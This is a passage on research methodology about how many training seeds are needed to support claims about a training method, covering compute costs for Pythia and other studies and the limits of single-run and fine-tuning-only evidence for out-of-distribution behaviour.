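The procedure is practical for small networks. Chen and colleagues reported 56 minutes for one ERM run on Camelyon17, so 29 runs would take about 27 hours. For large language models, the procedure can be too expensive. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that training its model suite with 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, and trained one copy of each model instead. PolyPythias later added more seeds, but only for the smaller models.

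Single runs are still common in pretraining research. *SPICE* (2026), a study of training across many machines, uses one seed per configuration and devotes the compute to tuning hyperparameters instead. It cites closely related work in which the standard deviation of validation loss across four seeds was at most 0.011. This reasonably justifies using single runs to compare losses on in-distribution data when the gaps are clearly larger than that. It would not support a claim about OOD behaviour, which can differ widely between runs with similar losses.

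*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, makes a similar distinction. One seed can be enough to show an effect that a researcher can measure many times within a run, such as a gain in speed, but not a 2-point gain in accuracy. It can never show that a method is stable across runs.

A developer who can do only one large training run can still test the resulting network thoroughly and make a claim about that network. Repeating the procedure with smaller models gives some evidence about the method, but the share of successful runs can change with size, as it did in the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute and is often practical at full size, but it covers only the last stage of training. In Yang and Park's experiment, most of the variance in OOD accuracy came from the choice of pretrained network,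 so 29 successful fine-tuning runs from one pretrained network would be little evidence of what would happen if pretraining were repeated.
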